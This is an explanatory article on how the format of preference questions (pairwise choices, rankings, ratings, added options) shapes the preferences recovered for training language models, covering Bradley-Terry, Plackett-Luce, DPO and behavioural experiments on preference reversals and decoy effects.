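# How the format of preference questions changes the human preferences recovered from them

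## What does a preference dataset ask people, and how are preferences inferred from their answers?

Preference data record which answers people like better. Developers of large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, collect these data by showing annotators, often paid contractors, a prompt and two or more model-written answers, and asking which they prefer. Each answer is a candidate response, and the candidate responses in one question form the choice set. A statistical model turns the annotators' replies into scores, and the developers then train the chatbot to write answers that would score well.

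A preference dataset may ask annotators to compare two responses, pick the best of several, rank them, or rate each one. These ways of asking are called elicitation formats. A statistical model then uses the annotators' answers to infer a score, ranking or distribution of tastes, which is called the recovered preference. There are good reasons to think that the recovered preference depends on the format. However, few experiments on people have varied only the number of responses shown, so much of the argument relies on proofs and simulations.

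### Four ways to ask about four responses

Suppose a user types "How do I tell my landlord that I'm leaving early?" and a developer samples four responses from a model. Response A is a short letter, ready to send. B is a longer letter that cites the lease. C gives advice but no letter. D tells the user to see a lawyer. One annotator likes them in that order, though she finds A and B very close and D useless. Her answer depends on the format of the question she is asked.

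| Format | Her reply | Possible replies | What the dataset keeps | What drops out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison of A and B | A | 2 | A beats B | How close the call was; everything about C and D |
| Best-of-four choice | A | 4 | A beats B, C and D | The order of B, C and D |
| Full ranking, no ties | A, B, C, D | 24 | The winner in all six pairs | The size of the gaps |
| Ratings from 1 to 7 | 6, 6, 4, 1 | 2,401 | A level for each response, and rough gaps | Her slight preference for A over B |

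The number of possible replies sets a crude upper limit on how much information one question can convey, and that limit is much higher for ratings than for choices or rankings. But a 6 from a generous annotator may mean the same as a 4 from a strict one, and the dataset doesn't directly show when this happens. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, note that absolute judgments carry more information but are harder to collect than relative ones, which come naturally to people. Only ratings let an annotator show that all four answers to a prompt are bad, since her choice or ranking would look the same if all four were good.

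### From replies to scores

The usual starting point is to assume that every response has a hidden score, and that annotators tend to pick the response with the higher score but do not always do so. The Bradley-Terry model makes this exact for two responses. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of A and B, then

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

The quantities $e^r$, which act as weights, are easier to work with than the scores $r$. Let the weights of A, B, C and D be 4, 3, 2 and 1, which correspond to scores of about 1.39, 1.10, 0.69 and 0. An annotator prefers A to B with probability 4/7, or 57%, and A to D with probability 4/5, or 80%.

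To fit the model, we run the same calculation backwards, from replies to scores. If 80 of 100 annotators prefer A to D, the gap between the two scores that makes those replies most probable is the logarithm of 80/20, which is 1.39. We can recover only the gaps, because adding 10 to all four scores would leave every probability unchanged, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove for comparisons and rankings in *Direct Preference Optimization*. We therefore cannot tell from the scores whether the four responses are all good or all bad.

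Luce's choice rule, which economists know as the multinomial logit model, extends the idea to a choice set $S$ of any size:

$$P(A \text{ from } S) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{r_j}}$$

With the same weights, a person choosing the best of four responses picks A with probability 4/10, B with 3/10, C with 2/10 and D with 1/10. With only two responses, this rule is the Bradley-Terry model.

For rankings, the Plackett-Luce model treats the annotator as making a series of best-of choices. She picks a favourite from the whole set, puts it aside, picks a favourite from the rest, and carries on until one response remains. The probability of the ranking A, B, C, D is

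$$\frac{4}{10} \times \frac{3}{6} \times \frac{2}{3} \approx 0.13$$

The reverse ranking has a probability just under 1%.

A developer can average ratings or train a model to predict them without using a choice model. Many developers want comparisons, though, and can get them by treating the higher-rated response in each pair as the winner. The ratings in the table (6, 6, 4 and 1) would yield five comparisons and one tie.

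### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

All of these formulas make the strong assumption that a response has one score, whatever else is on the screen. Luce's rule therefore satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that the odds between two options do not change when other options are added or removed. Dividing the probability of A by the probability of B cancels the sum in the denominator and leaves $e^{r_A - r_B}$. The odds of A against B are 4 to 3 when the two appear alone, 40 to 30 (the same ratio) in the set of four, and still 4 to 3 if the developer removes D.

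A single pairwise comparison cannot violate the condition, since there is no third option to remove. Developers assume the condition holds when they fit scores to pairs and use them to predict which of many responses people would like best, or when they fit scores to best-of-four choices and interpret them as pairwise odds. The Plackett-Luce model assumes it at every step of a ranking, because an annotator who has ranked A first is supposed to weigh B against C for second place as if A had never been there.

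Luce's rule can mispredict choices when two responses are nearly identical. Suppose the developer adds a fifth response, identical to A except for one word. Under Luce's rule, it also gets a weight of 4, and the share choosing B falls from 30% to 21%. But people who liked B best have no reason to switch, so A and its copy would more likely split A's original 40% evenly while B keeps its 30%. The odds of A against B would then change from 4:3 to 2:3.

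*Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) sets out a derivation of Luce's rule that shows why near-copies are a problem for it. In the derivation, an annotator's liking for each response is its score plus a random shock, and she picks the response she likes most at that moment. Luce's rule results if the shocks are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve (the Gumbel distribution). Shocks to near-copies are not independent, because an annotator who happens to like one will like the other. Economists have models for correlated shocks, including the probit and nested logit models, but most methods for training language models still use Bradley-Terry.

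People may also depart from the condition for psychological reasons, as when a poor third response makes one of the other two look better, which researchers call a context effect. Separately, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) notes that people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a cycle that no set of scores can reproduce.

### From scores to a trained model

Annotators can judge only a tiny fraction of the answers a chatbot might give, so developers train a neural network, called a reward model, to score any response to a given prompt. Training adjusts the network to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry model. If an annotator chose A over D and the network's scores imply an 80% chance of that choice, the penalty is $-\ln 0.8$, or 0.22. If she had chosen D, the penalty would be $-\ln 0.2$, or 1.61, and the network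 would change more.

The earlier example used 100 annotators for simplicity. According to a comparison in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), two well-known datasets, HH-RLHF and PRISM, have one annotator per prompt. The reward model therefore has to pool answers across similar prompts, so a real disagreement between two annotators can look the same as an inconsistency in one of them.

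In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers also penalise the chatbot for drifting from the model it started as, because the reward model is unreliable on text unlike what it was trained on. A number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues derive the ideal outcome, in which each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's score.

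Under this formula, small differences in score can have large effects on the model's output. Suppose the original model gave A, B, C and D equally often, and no other answers. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model gives them 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, it gives A about 95% of the time, B about 5%, and C and D almost never, even though annotators preferred A to B by only 57 to 43. If a different elicitation format had swapped the scores of A and B, the model would give B about 95% of the time instead. Real training never matches the formula exactly, but it changes the output in the same direction.

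Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips the separate reward model. It turns the formula around, so that the chatbot's own probabilities stand in for the scores:

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \text{constant}$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the chatbot gives response $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the probability that the original model gave it. The constant is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model takes the difference between two scores. In the example with $\beta = 0.1$, A rose from 25% to about 95% and B fell from 25% to about 5%. With the unrounded figures, the formula gives a gap of 0.29, the same as the gap between the original scores. Developers can therefore train the chatbot directly on pairs. DPO is simpler than RLHF, but it still assumes the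 Bradley-Terry model, so it doesn't protect against a wrong choice model. The paper also gives a Plackett-Luce version for rankings.

### What happens to rankings in practice

Even when developers collect rankings, they often train on pairs. The best-known case is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They hired about 40 contractors, who rated each output from 1 to 7 for overall quality and then ranked all the outputs for the same prompt. Each prompt had four to nine outputs to rank, mainly because ranking was a faster way to gather comparisons. The instructions encouraged ties between outputs of similar quality.

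The team then split each ranking into all its possible pairs, 6 for four outputs and 36 for nine, and dropped the ties. When they shuffled pairs from different prompts together, the reward model overfitted after one pass through the data. Keeping all the pairs from a prompt in the same training step prevented the overfitting and saved computation.

The statistical model still scores a ranking as a set of separate comparisons. With the weights used above, the chance that six separate comparisons all agree with the order A, B, C, D is about 9%, against 13% under Plackett-Luce. The figures differ because six separate comparisons can come out in 64 ways, of which only 24 form a ranking and the rest contain cycles. If annotators follow Plackett-Luce, splitting rankings into pairs does little harm. That model implies that A ranks above B with the Bradley-Terry probability, so with enough data the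 pairs still lead to the right scores. They do overstate the amount of evidence, since six pairs from one person are not six independent opinions. If annotators do not follow Plackett-Luce, the two methods may produce different scores. In either case, dropping ties loses information, because the data do not record that an annotator found A and B equally good.

Recent datasets vary in what they ask. Zhang and colleagues had annotators choose the best of four responses for their Community Alignment dataset. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes two datasets that use ratings instead. People score each response from 0 to 4 on five attributes in HelpSteer, while the language model GPT-4 does the scoring in UltraFeedback. Training still commonly uses pairs. Tang and Feng note that in many academic studies, a reward model scores several responses and the researchers keep only the highest and the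 lowest as the pair.

Pairwise comparisons have also become more detailed. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), an NVIDIA dataset of more than 40,000 samples, three to five annotators judged each pair on a six-step scale, from one response being "much better" to the other being "much better", with a further option for "neither response is valid". The scale keeps some of the information about how close the two responses are, which a simple choice between them would lose. But the processing then removes information about disagreement between annotators. The team kept only the three labels that agreed most, averaged and rounded them, discarded samples where even those three were far apart, and left ties out of reward-model training. Suppose five annotators gave −2, −2, −1, +2 and +3, where negative numbers favour the first response. The dataset would record −2, with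 no trace of the two people who preferred the other response. This is sensible cleaning if those two were careless, but if they had different tastes, it removes a minority view before anyone has fitted a model. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the high agreement they report between annotators is partly a result of this filtering.

### Three meanings of a format effect

The claim that "the format changes preferences" can mean three different things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

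The claim that question format changes the recovered preferences can mean that people answer differently when the format changes. An annotator who prefers response A to B when she sees only those two might prefer B to A once C is also shown, or her ratings might imply a different order from her rankings. Testing this claim about behaviour requires experiments on people.

The same tastes can also give a different summary when the question changes. Suppose 40 of 100 annotators rank three responses A, B, C, another 35 rank them C, B, A, and the remaining 25 rank them B, C, A. If asked for a single favourite, 40 choose A, 35 choose C and 25 choose B, so B comes last. If asked about pairs, 60 prefer B to A and 65 prefer B to C, so B comes first. B also comes first on the Borda score, which is an option's average share of pairwise wins. Each annotator answers both questions consistently from the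 same ranking. The example shows that this can happen, but not how often it does with real annotators.

Finally, it can mean that the data cannot distinguish between different populations. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) prove this in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*. If half of a population has exactly the opposite tastes to the other half, then for any pair of responses, the share of the first half that prefers A equals the share of the second half that prefers B, so the total is always 50–50. A population in which everyone is indifferent also splits 50–50. If each annotator makes only one comparison, adding more annotators does not help distinguish these two populations. Drawing on earlier work in econometrics, Chidambaram and colleagues argue that one choice among three responses per annotator is enough to recover the distribution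 of tastes, provided that scores are a weighted sum of known features and the responses on offer vary enough.

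## Do people express the same preferences when they rate and when they compare?

Psychologists have found that changing the question can reverse people's preferences. In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked 261 male undergraduates to choose between pairs of bets, and later to put a price on each bet separately. One bet in each pair gave a better chance of winning, and the other offered a larger prize. Students who chose the safer bet often put a higher price on the one with the larger prize.

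One student's answers show how large the reversal could be. Bet A gave him 11 chances in 36 of winning 1,600 points, and otherwise he lost 150. Bet B gave him 35 chances in 36 of winning 400 points, and otherwise he lost 100. The average payoffs were almost equal, about 385 points for A and 386 for B. Lichtenstein and Slovic report that he chose B all three times, yet priced A at 500, 650 and 550 points and B at 400 every time. If he had used one score per bet for both tasks, he would have given the bet he chose the higher price.

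Lichtenstein and Slovic argued that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards for its other features. A choice has no such starting point, so the prize matters less. The student's price for B fits this account, since he gave the full prize of 400 points and took nothing off for the small chance of losing. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, they found the same pattern among casino patrons in Las Vegas, for bets that won money on average and for bets that lost it. They suggested that people give more weight to features that match the form of the answer, so a question about an amount of money draws attention to amounts of money.

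Something similar could happen when people rate chatbot responses, but we can't infer the direction from the bets. A bet has only a few features, and one of them obviously matches a price. It is much less obvious whether a scale from 1 to 7 would lead people to give more weight to accuracy, tone or length.

Slovic later argued that people often construct a preference while answering, from whichever considerations seem relevant at the time, rather than consulting a complete order of preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply this argument to the data used to train chatbots. The annotator in the earlier example read four responses about leaving a tenancy early. If she sees only the short letter, she may judge it by whether she could send it, and so rate it highly. If she sees it beside the longer letter, she may notice that the short one doesn't mention the lease.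 Both judgments would be sincere, and neither is necessarily a better guide to a preference she held beforehand. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, but they expect more trouble with ambiguous questions and questions about values.

### Ratings and comparisons of chatbot responses

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) was an early test of whether the two formats agree on chatbot responses. It used 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Thirteen crowdworkers rated the responses one at a time from 1 to 7, and thirteen others compared them in pairs and could answer "equal". Four people judged each item, and the main analysis combined three of their answers. The researchers then converted the ratings into pairwise preferences, counting equal ratings as ties.

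Ratings and comparisons led to different verdicts on about 60% of the pairs. The paper's text reports 58% for people and 59.4% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, a language model that did the same tasks, but its tables swap these numbers. The figure counts every mismatch, including a tie in one format and a narrow win in the other. The result is less dramatic when those cases are separated from the ones where the two formats produced opposite winners.

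| Verdicts from ratings and comparisons | People | People, if formats were unrelated | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo, if formats were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% | 33% | 42.0% | 38% |
| Tie in one format, winner in the other | 45.0% | 46% | 49.1% | 50% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 20% | 8.9% | 11% |

The "unrelated" columns are calculated from the paper's totals. They assume that each format keeps its overall share of ties and wins, but that a pair's verdict in one format does not help predict its verdict in the other.

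For people, only 14% of the pairs were true reversals, where the two formats picked different winners, and about three-quarters of the mismatches involved a tie. Rounding may have created some of these ties. When the team measured agreement between raters, they averaged three ratings and rounded to the nearest whole number. If they did the same here, averages of 5.67 and 6.33 would both have become 6. But even when both formats produced a winner, the winners differed in 34% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

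To tell whether the format caused these mismatches, we need to know how often people disagree when the format stays the same. Bansal and colleagues measured this for comparisons by checking a fourth annotator's answer against the majority of the other three. They gave one point for a match and half a point when one answer was a tie and the other picked a winner, and agreement came to 62.7%. By the same scoring, agreement between ratings and comparisons was 63.1%. Switching format therefore produced about as much disagreement as asking one more person the same question.

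This does not show that the format had no effect. If the format makes no difference, two combined verdicts should agree more often than 62.7% of the time, because three people's combined verdict should be steadier than one person's. We can't tell from the study how much more often. Agreement was low in any case, since unrelated verdicts would have agreed about 56% of the time. All the responses came from the same small model, and many may have been about equally good.

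The study also used different people for rating and comparing, unlike the experiments on bets, so it cannot show that any individual reversed a preference. A test in the appendix comes closer to isolating the effect of the number of responses on screen. The team collected ratings from 1 to 7 again, this time with both responses visible, and the verdicts differed from those of the separate ratings in 58% of 500 pairs. Here too, the team did not repeat the separate ratings, so it is unclear how much of the 58% was due to seeing the responses together.

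Annotators' explanations suggest that raters and comparers sometimes looked for different things. In one example, people who compared two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while people who rated the responses separately marked the dense one down. However, the paper's abstract describes a case in which raters liked density and comparers cared more about accuracy. The reversal with the bets had a predictable direction, but these examples do not show one.

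The format of the judgments also affected which of two reward models looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons. For each of 553 new prompts, Alpaca-7B wrote 64 responses and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. Crowdworkers then judged these picks, along with a random Alpaca response, against answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. When they judged by comparison, the random response won 33.9% of the time, the ratings-trained model's pick 39.2%, and the comparison-trained model's pick 45.1%. When they judged by rating, the two picks improved on the random response by about the same amount, 5 and 4.3 percentage points.

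A developer who evaluated with comparisons would conclude that comparison data was twice as useful, while one who evaluated with ratings would see no real difference. The same pattern appeared when GPT-3.5-Turbo was the judge. With 553 prompts, chance can move a win rate by around 4 points, so the ratings-trained model's slight lead under ratings could be due to chance. Ratings also produce more ties, which pull every win rate towards 50%. That would shrink both improvements but would not by itself make them equal.

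### Changing the question, the training or the information

People's preferences can also change when the format stays a pairwise comparison. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, showed people pairs of short paths taken by a vehicle on a grid. The vehicle lost a point for each move and gained one for each coin and 50 for reaching its goal. Because the researchers first taught everyone these rules, they knew what each person was supposed to value.

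People could still sensibly judge a path in two ways. They could add up the points the vehicle earned along it (its partial return) or consider how far the vehicle's decisions fell short of the best available ones (its regret). A path that collects a coin while heading away from the goal can be better than another path by partial return but worse by regret.

In the first experiment, the researchers displayed either the partial return or the regret beside each path, without telling people to use it. Compared with a control group, people's choices moved towards whichever measure they saw, with about 40 people in each group. In the second, groups of 10 learned to calculate one of the measures, and their choices moved towards it too. These effects were statistically significant for both measures. When people learned a measure in one game and then judged paths in another, only training in partial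 return had a significant effect. Regret takes more work to calculate, and the researchers suspected that people were tired. The control group's choices were also already fairly close to what regret would predict, which left less room for training to have an effect.

Changing only the wording had smaller effects. Groups of nine answered "Which path do you prefer?", "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The question about outcomes moved choices significantly towards partial return, while the one about decision-making moved them slightly towards regret, though the shift towards regret could have been due to chance. In a version of the game with random teleports, a fourth wording, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", moved choices significantly towards regret, although the researchers had designed it to encourage a different measure.

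Since everyone learned the same scoring rules, their choices probably changed because they applied those rules differently. An instruction to pick the "better" response might also lead some annotators to judge the result and others the reasoning. The experiments did not test this, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the difference between their measures mostly disappears when people judge single responses, as they do in most chatbot training. Training people to follow a measure also did not always produce more useful data. After training in partial return, people's choices were easier to predict, but the reward functions learned from them led to good driving less often than those learned from the control group's choices.

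### Unstable ratings and unnoticed swaps

Ratings can vary a lot even when the question stays the same. In PRISM, people score chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. Ghafouri and colleagues matched near-identical prompts that the same person had seen, and counted a pair as inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, and the median annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their pairs.

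These figures probably overstate the problem. In 70 of the 135 inconsistent pairs with identical prompts, the responses differed, and an annotator may have good reasons to score different responses differently.

Better evidence comes from 44 cases in which someone gave different scores to the same response, from the same model, to the same prompt. The scores differed by 35 points on average. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at both 87 and 54.

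The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, meaning that the person had no real opinion to report, and 14 as constructed preferences. They attributed four to mistakes in doing the task and one to a real but unsettled opinion. These labels are the researchers' interpretations of the content, since nobody interviewed the annotators. The 44 cases also don't show how common instability is, because the researchers selected them for having different scores.

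In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts made what the researchers considered the same request in different words, and in 17% of 281 cases one person's ratings of the two differed by more than 30 points. For two of the pairs, the individual differences averaged out, and the group averages were nearly the same (6.2 and 6.2 for one pair, 48.2 and 49.3 for the other). The third pair asked for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and its averages were 80 and 65. If the two wordings are equivalent, collecting more ratings would not remove this difference. But one of them mentions "ignoring alarms", which some people may have considered worse.

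Ghafouri and colleagues also report that for 18.6% of prompts, leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reverses the majority's verdict on whether the prompt is harmful. The more consistent half rated harm about 13 points higher than the rest, and the researchers conclude that inconsistency is linked to leniency. Part of this link may come from the scale, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 will look consistent even if she reads carelessly.

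Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people notice when someone swaps their recorded choice. Earlier experiments had found choice blindness, the failure to notice such a swap, with photographs of faces and with moral opinions. Wu had 50 people each compare 20 pairs of chatbot responses from the HH-RLHF dataset. After some of the comparisons, Wu showed them the response they had supposedly chosen on a new page and asked them to justify it. For four comparisons per person, Wu showed the response they had rejected instead.

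Participants pointed out the swap in only 9% of 200 trials, and 39 of the 50 never did. One participant had preferred an explanation of why people link Lucifer to the planet Venus. When the page showed the other response instead, which confused Lucifer with the planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

This result does not show that the original choices were unstable. The second page displayed only one response, so people had to remember the other. Wu counted a swap as noticed only if the participant explicitly mentioned it, but 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, either during the task or in a questionnaire afterwards. Some justifications described the response the person had originally chosen, which suggests that they retained something of their original preference. Ordinary annotation also does not involve swaps. The experiment is better evidence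 against relying on annotators' explanations to check their choices, because people can give convincing reasons for choices they never made.

Replacing the annotators with language models does not clearly solve this problem. Wu told 15 models that they had chosen the response they had in fact rejected, and nine of them almost always corrected the error. But when their earlier reasoning was missing from the conversation, four models became much more likely to accept the false claim. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 52%.

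### How much of this is ordinary noise?

Chance could explain much of this evidence. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person's answers to the same question can vary, especially when two responses are close. In the earlier example, annotators preferred A to B with probability 57%. If an annotator answered that question twice, independently and with this probability each time, her answers would differ 49% of the time. Even for A against D, where the probability is 80%, they would differ 32% of the time. Bansal and colleagues found opposite winners in 34% of the pairs where both formats produced one. We would see the same rate if format had no effect and annotators independently picked the better response 78% of the time in each format.

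A statistical model can also cope with a good deal of random error. Suppose annotators accidentally give the opposite answer with probability $\epsilon$. If $P$ is the true probability of preferring A to B, the recorded share is

$$P_{\text{recorded}} = (1-\epsilon)P + \epsilon(1-P)$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$, a preference of 57% becomes 56% and one of 80% becomes 74%. The gaps between scores shrink, but their order stays the same as long as $\epsilon$ is below one half. Wu found a similar pattern in reward models trained on HH-RLHF. Flipping 10% of the labels at random lowered their accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses halved when about 16% of labels were randomly flipped for a small model and 33% for a larger one.

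Random answers from people with no opinion are not necessarily a problem. If annotators do not care which of two greetings they get, their choices will split evenly and the greetings will get equal scores, which accurately reflects their indifference.

Noise can therefore account for much of the disagreement between ratings and comparisons in Bansal and colleagues' study. This fits their finding that the pairs on which the two methods conflicted had closer ratings, and that annotators who compared those pairs disagreed more with each other. Noise can also explain the two PluriHarms pairs whose averages matched. It may explain some of the choice blindness too, since people might not notice a swap between two responses they liked about equally. Wu did not test this in people, but the language models accepted false claims more often when their first preference was weak.

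Noise near a tie cannot explain a consistent change in one direction. In the experiments on bets, pricing favoured the larger prize, and the student repeated both his choice and his higher price for the bet he had rejected. The question about immediate outcomes moved choices on the grid towards partial return. The averages for the reactor prompts may also show a consistent change, if the wordings are equivalent. Adding annotators makes an estimate more precise but does not remove an error that has a direction.

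Errors of this kind can do much more damage than random ones. In another of Wu's tests, flipping the labels of the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the reward model's signal, while flipping the same number of pairs with the largest gaps left most of it intact. Flipping all the close pairs resembles a question format that consistently favours the worse of two close responses. It does not simulate people guessing on those pairs, because guesses would be wrong only about half the time.

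A richer model might also handle consistent errors. Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that researchers can add terms for individual annotators and questions, but reply that missing opinions, constructed preferences and misread instructions need different remedies, and that a single noise term would mix them together. Researchers could also add a term for the format if the same people answered in both formats and repeated some questions. They could then estimate how far ratings and comparisons differ beyond ordinary noise, but this would not determine which of the two to train on. For the student with the bets, such a model would rank A first by price and B first by choice, and someone would still have to decide which order to call his preference.

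## Does adding a third option change which of two answers people prefer?

Experiments on consumer choice show that a third option can change how people choose between two others. Trueblood (2013), in *Not Just for Consumers*, names three effects central to this research. In the similarity effect, a new option draws more choices away from the option it resembles than from the other. In the attraction effect, a new option that is plainly worse than one of the originals makes people choose that original more often. In the compromise effect, people choose an option more often because the new one makes it the middle of the three.

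The table shows one case of each, from experiments on students reported in *Choice Based on Reasons* (Simonson, 1989) and *Choice in Context* (Simonson and Tversky, 1992).

| Effect | Original pair | Shares before | Option added | Shares of the pair after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Mid-grade petrol and premium petrol | 67% and 33% | Regular petrol | 23% and 29% |
| Attraction | $1.90 beer and $2.80 beer | 31% and 69% | A $2.20 beer of the same quality as the $1.90 one | 43% and 55% |
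| Compromise | 12-hour battery and 14-hour battery | 57% and 43% | A 10-hour battery, on display but unavailable | 66% and 34% |

In all three cases, the odds of choosing one of the original two options over the other changed, so the pooled choices violate independence of irrelevant alternatives. But pooled choices can violate it even when nobody's preferences depend on which other options are available.

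### When a mixture of tastes is enough

The standard illustration comes from transport economics and, like the earlier example with response A, adds a near-copy of an existing option. Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus, and the bus company then paints half of its buses blue. Half of the commuters will still drive, a quarter will take a red bus and a quarter a blue one, whereas Luce's rule predicts that only a third will drive. The odds of car against red bus go from 1:1 to 2:1, although no commuter's ranking of car and bus has changed.

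The same thing can happen within one person over many days. In *Elimination by aspects* (1972), Tversky proposed that people simplify a decision by taking one feature at a time and dropping the options that lack it. Someone booking a hotel might first drop those with fewer than three stars, then those far from the beach. In his mathematical model, the order of features is random, but important features are more likely to come first. A commuter who is equally likely to start with "privacy" or "no parking" will drive half the time and take each bus a quarter of the time, so her choices violate independence of irrelevant alternatives too.

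According to *Error Theory for Elimination by Aspects* (Kohli and Jedidi, 2015), Tversky's model is a random utility model, meaning it assumes randomly varying scores, as does the derivation of Luce's rule from random shocks. A group of people with different fixed tastes can therefore produce the same choice shares as one person whose priorities vary from day to day.

The petrol example in the table fits this explanation. Simonson and Tversky offered groups of just over 50 students regular petrol at $1.01 a gallon, mid-grade at $1.14 and premium at $1.21. When regular was added to the other two, 48% chose it. Under Luce's rule, 35% would have chosen mid-grade and 17% premium, but 23% chose mid-grade and 29% premium. Presumably students who would have chosen mid-grade to save money chose regular instead, while those who wanted the best petrol still chose premium. The evidence is not strong,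 since only one of the four comparisons of this kind was statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

Similarity also did not fully explain the results. When Simonson and Tversky priced mid-grade at $1.08 instead, adding regular petrol raised mid-grade's share from 68% to 88% among students who chose either mid-grade or premium. They explain both results by comparing the cost of each step up in quality. At $1.14, moving from regular to mid-grade costs 13 cents and moving on to premium costs only 7, so mid-grade looks like poor value. At $1.08, the first step costs 7 cents and the second costs 13, so mid-grade looks like better value.

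A stricter test can rule out fixed tastes altogether. If a person's favourite among three options is A, then A is also her favourite when she chooses between A and one of the others. Adding an option can take people away from A, but it cannot bring anyone to A. For a choice set $S$ that lies within a larger set $T$, this means

$$P(A \text{ from } S) \geq P(A \text{ from } T)$$

Regularity is the condition that adding an option to a set never raises the share of people who choose an option already in it. Any mixture of people with fixed rankings satisfies regularity, as do Luce's rule and elimination by aspects. If an option's share rises by more than chance allows when the set grows, at least some people's preferences must have depended on which options were in the set.

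### A worse option can help a better one

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, tried to produce choices that violate this condition. They asked 153 business students to choose among options within six categories: cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, camera film and television sets. Each option was described by two numbers. One beer cost $1.80 for a six-pack and had a quality rating of 50, and another cost $2.60 and was rated 70. The researchers then added a decoy, such as a $1.80 beer rated 40. This decoy is worse than the original $1.80 beer, which has the same price and a higher rating, but it is still cheaper than the $2.60 beer.

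Almost nobody chose the decoys, but adding them changed how people chose between the other two options. On average, an option's share was 9.2 percentage points higher with a decoy inferior to it than with no decoy. The average gain ranged from 2 points for lotteries to 16 for televisions. In one of the larger cases, a car's share rose from 44% to 66%. Options gained about 13 points when the decoy was even worse on the feature where they were already weak, as with the beer rated 40. They gained only 4 points, which could have been chance, when the decoy fell between the two original options on the other feature.

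Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again without the decoys, which gives some, though weaker, evidence about individuals. In 109 of 552 cases, a student had switched between the two original options. With the decoy present, 69 of these choices had gone to the option it was meant to help and 40 to the other one. If students were merely inconsistent, the split should have been roughly even. The excess of 29 is about 5% of all the choices. Most of the switching was probably noise of the kind that affects repeated judgments in any format. Huber and colleagues suggest that some students repeated their earlier answers, which would have hidden part of the effect.

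Huber and colleagues suggest several ways that adding a useless option, or decoy, could change people's choices. A very poor option may make a moderate difference in quality seem smaller. People may also compare options in pairs and count wins, in which case the decoy gives an easy win to the option that is clearly better than it. Simonson proposed that people who cannot decide between two options look for a reason to choose one, and being clearly better than the decoy is a reason that is hard to dispute.

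In a study of 372 students, Simonson told some of them that classmates would evaluate their choices and might ask them to justify them. The attraction effect was stronger in this group. Which option gained also depended on the decoy. The $1.90 beer's share was 31% when the only alternative was the $2.80 beer, 43% when a decoy inferior to the $1.90 beer was added, and 19% when the decoy was inferior to the $2.80 beer.

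### Options in the middle

Adding a new option can make an existing one more popular even when the new option is not inferior to any other. Simonson's battery experiment shows this most clearly, because the options people could choose stayed the same. Students picked between a battery that lasted 12 hours, with a 2% chance of corrosion, and one that lasted 14 hours, with a 4% chance. Some also saw a third battery that they could not choose. Among students who saw only the first two, 57% chose the 12-hour battery. That share was 66% when the third battery lasted 10 hours with no risk of corrosion, and 40% when it lasted 16 hours with a 6% risk.

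Nobody could choose the unavailable battery, so it cannot have caused these differences by taking choices away from the other options. Across five product categories, an option's share was 17.5 points higher on average when it was the middle option. Expecting to justify the choice did not reliably strengthen this effect, although it had in a pilot study.

Simonson and Tversky asked students to choose between real cameras from a catalogue. The students split evenly between a Minolta at $169.99 and a better one at $239.99. When the choice also included a $469.99 model, 22% chose the cheapest camera, 57% the middle one and 21% the most expensive. The middle camera's rise from 50% to 57% could be chance, so this case does not clearly violate regularity, the rule that adding an option never increases another option's share. But among students who chose one of the two cheaper cameras, the middle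 camera's share rose from 50% to 72%, which is too large a rise to be chance.

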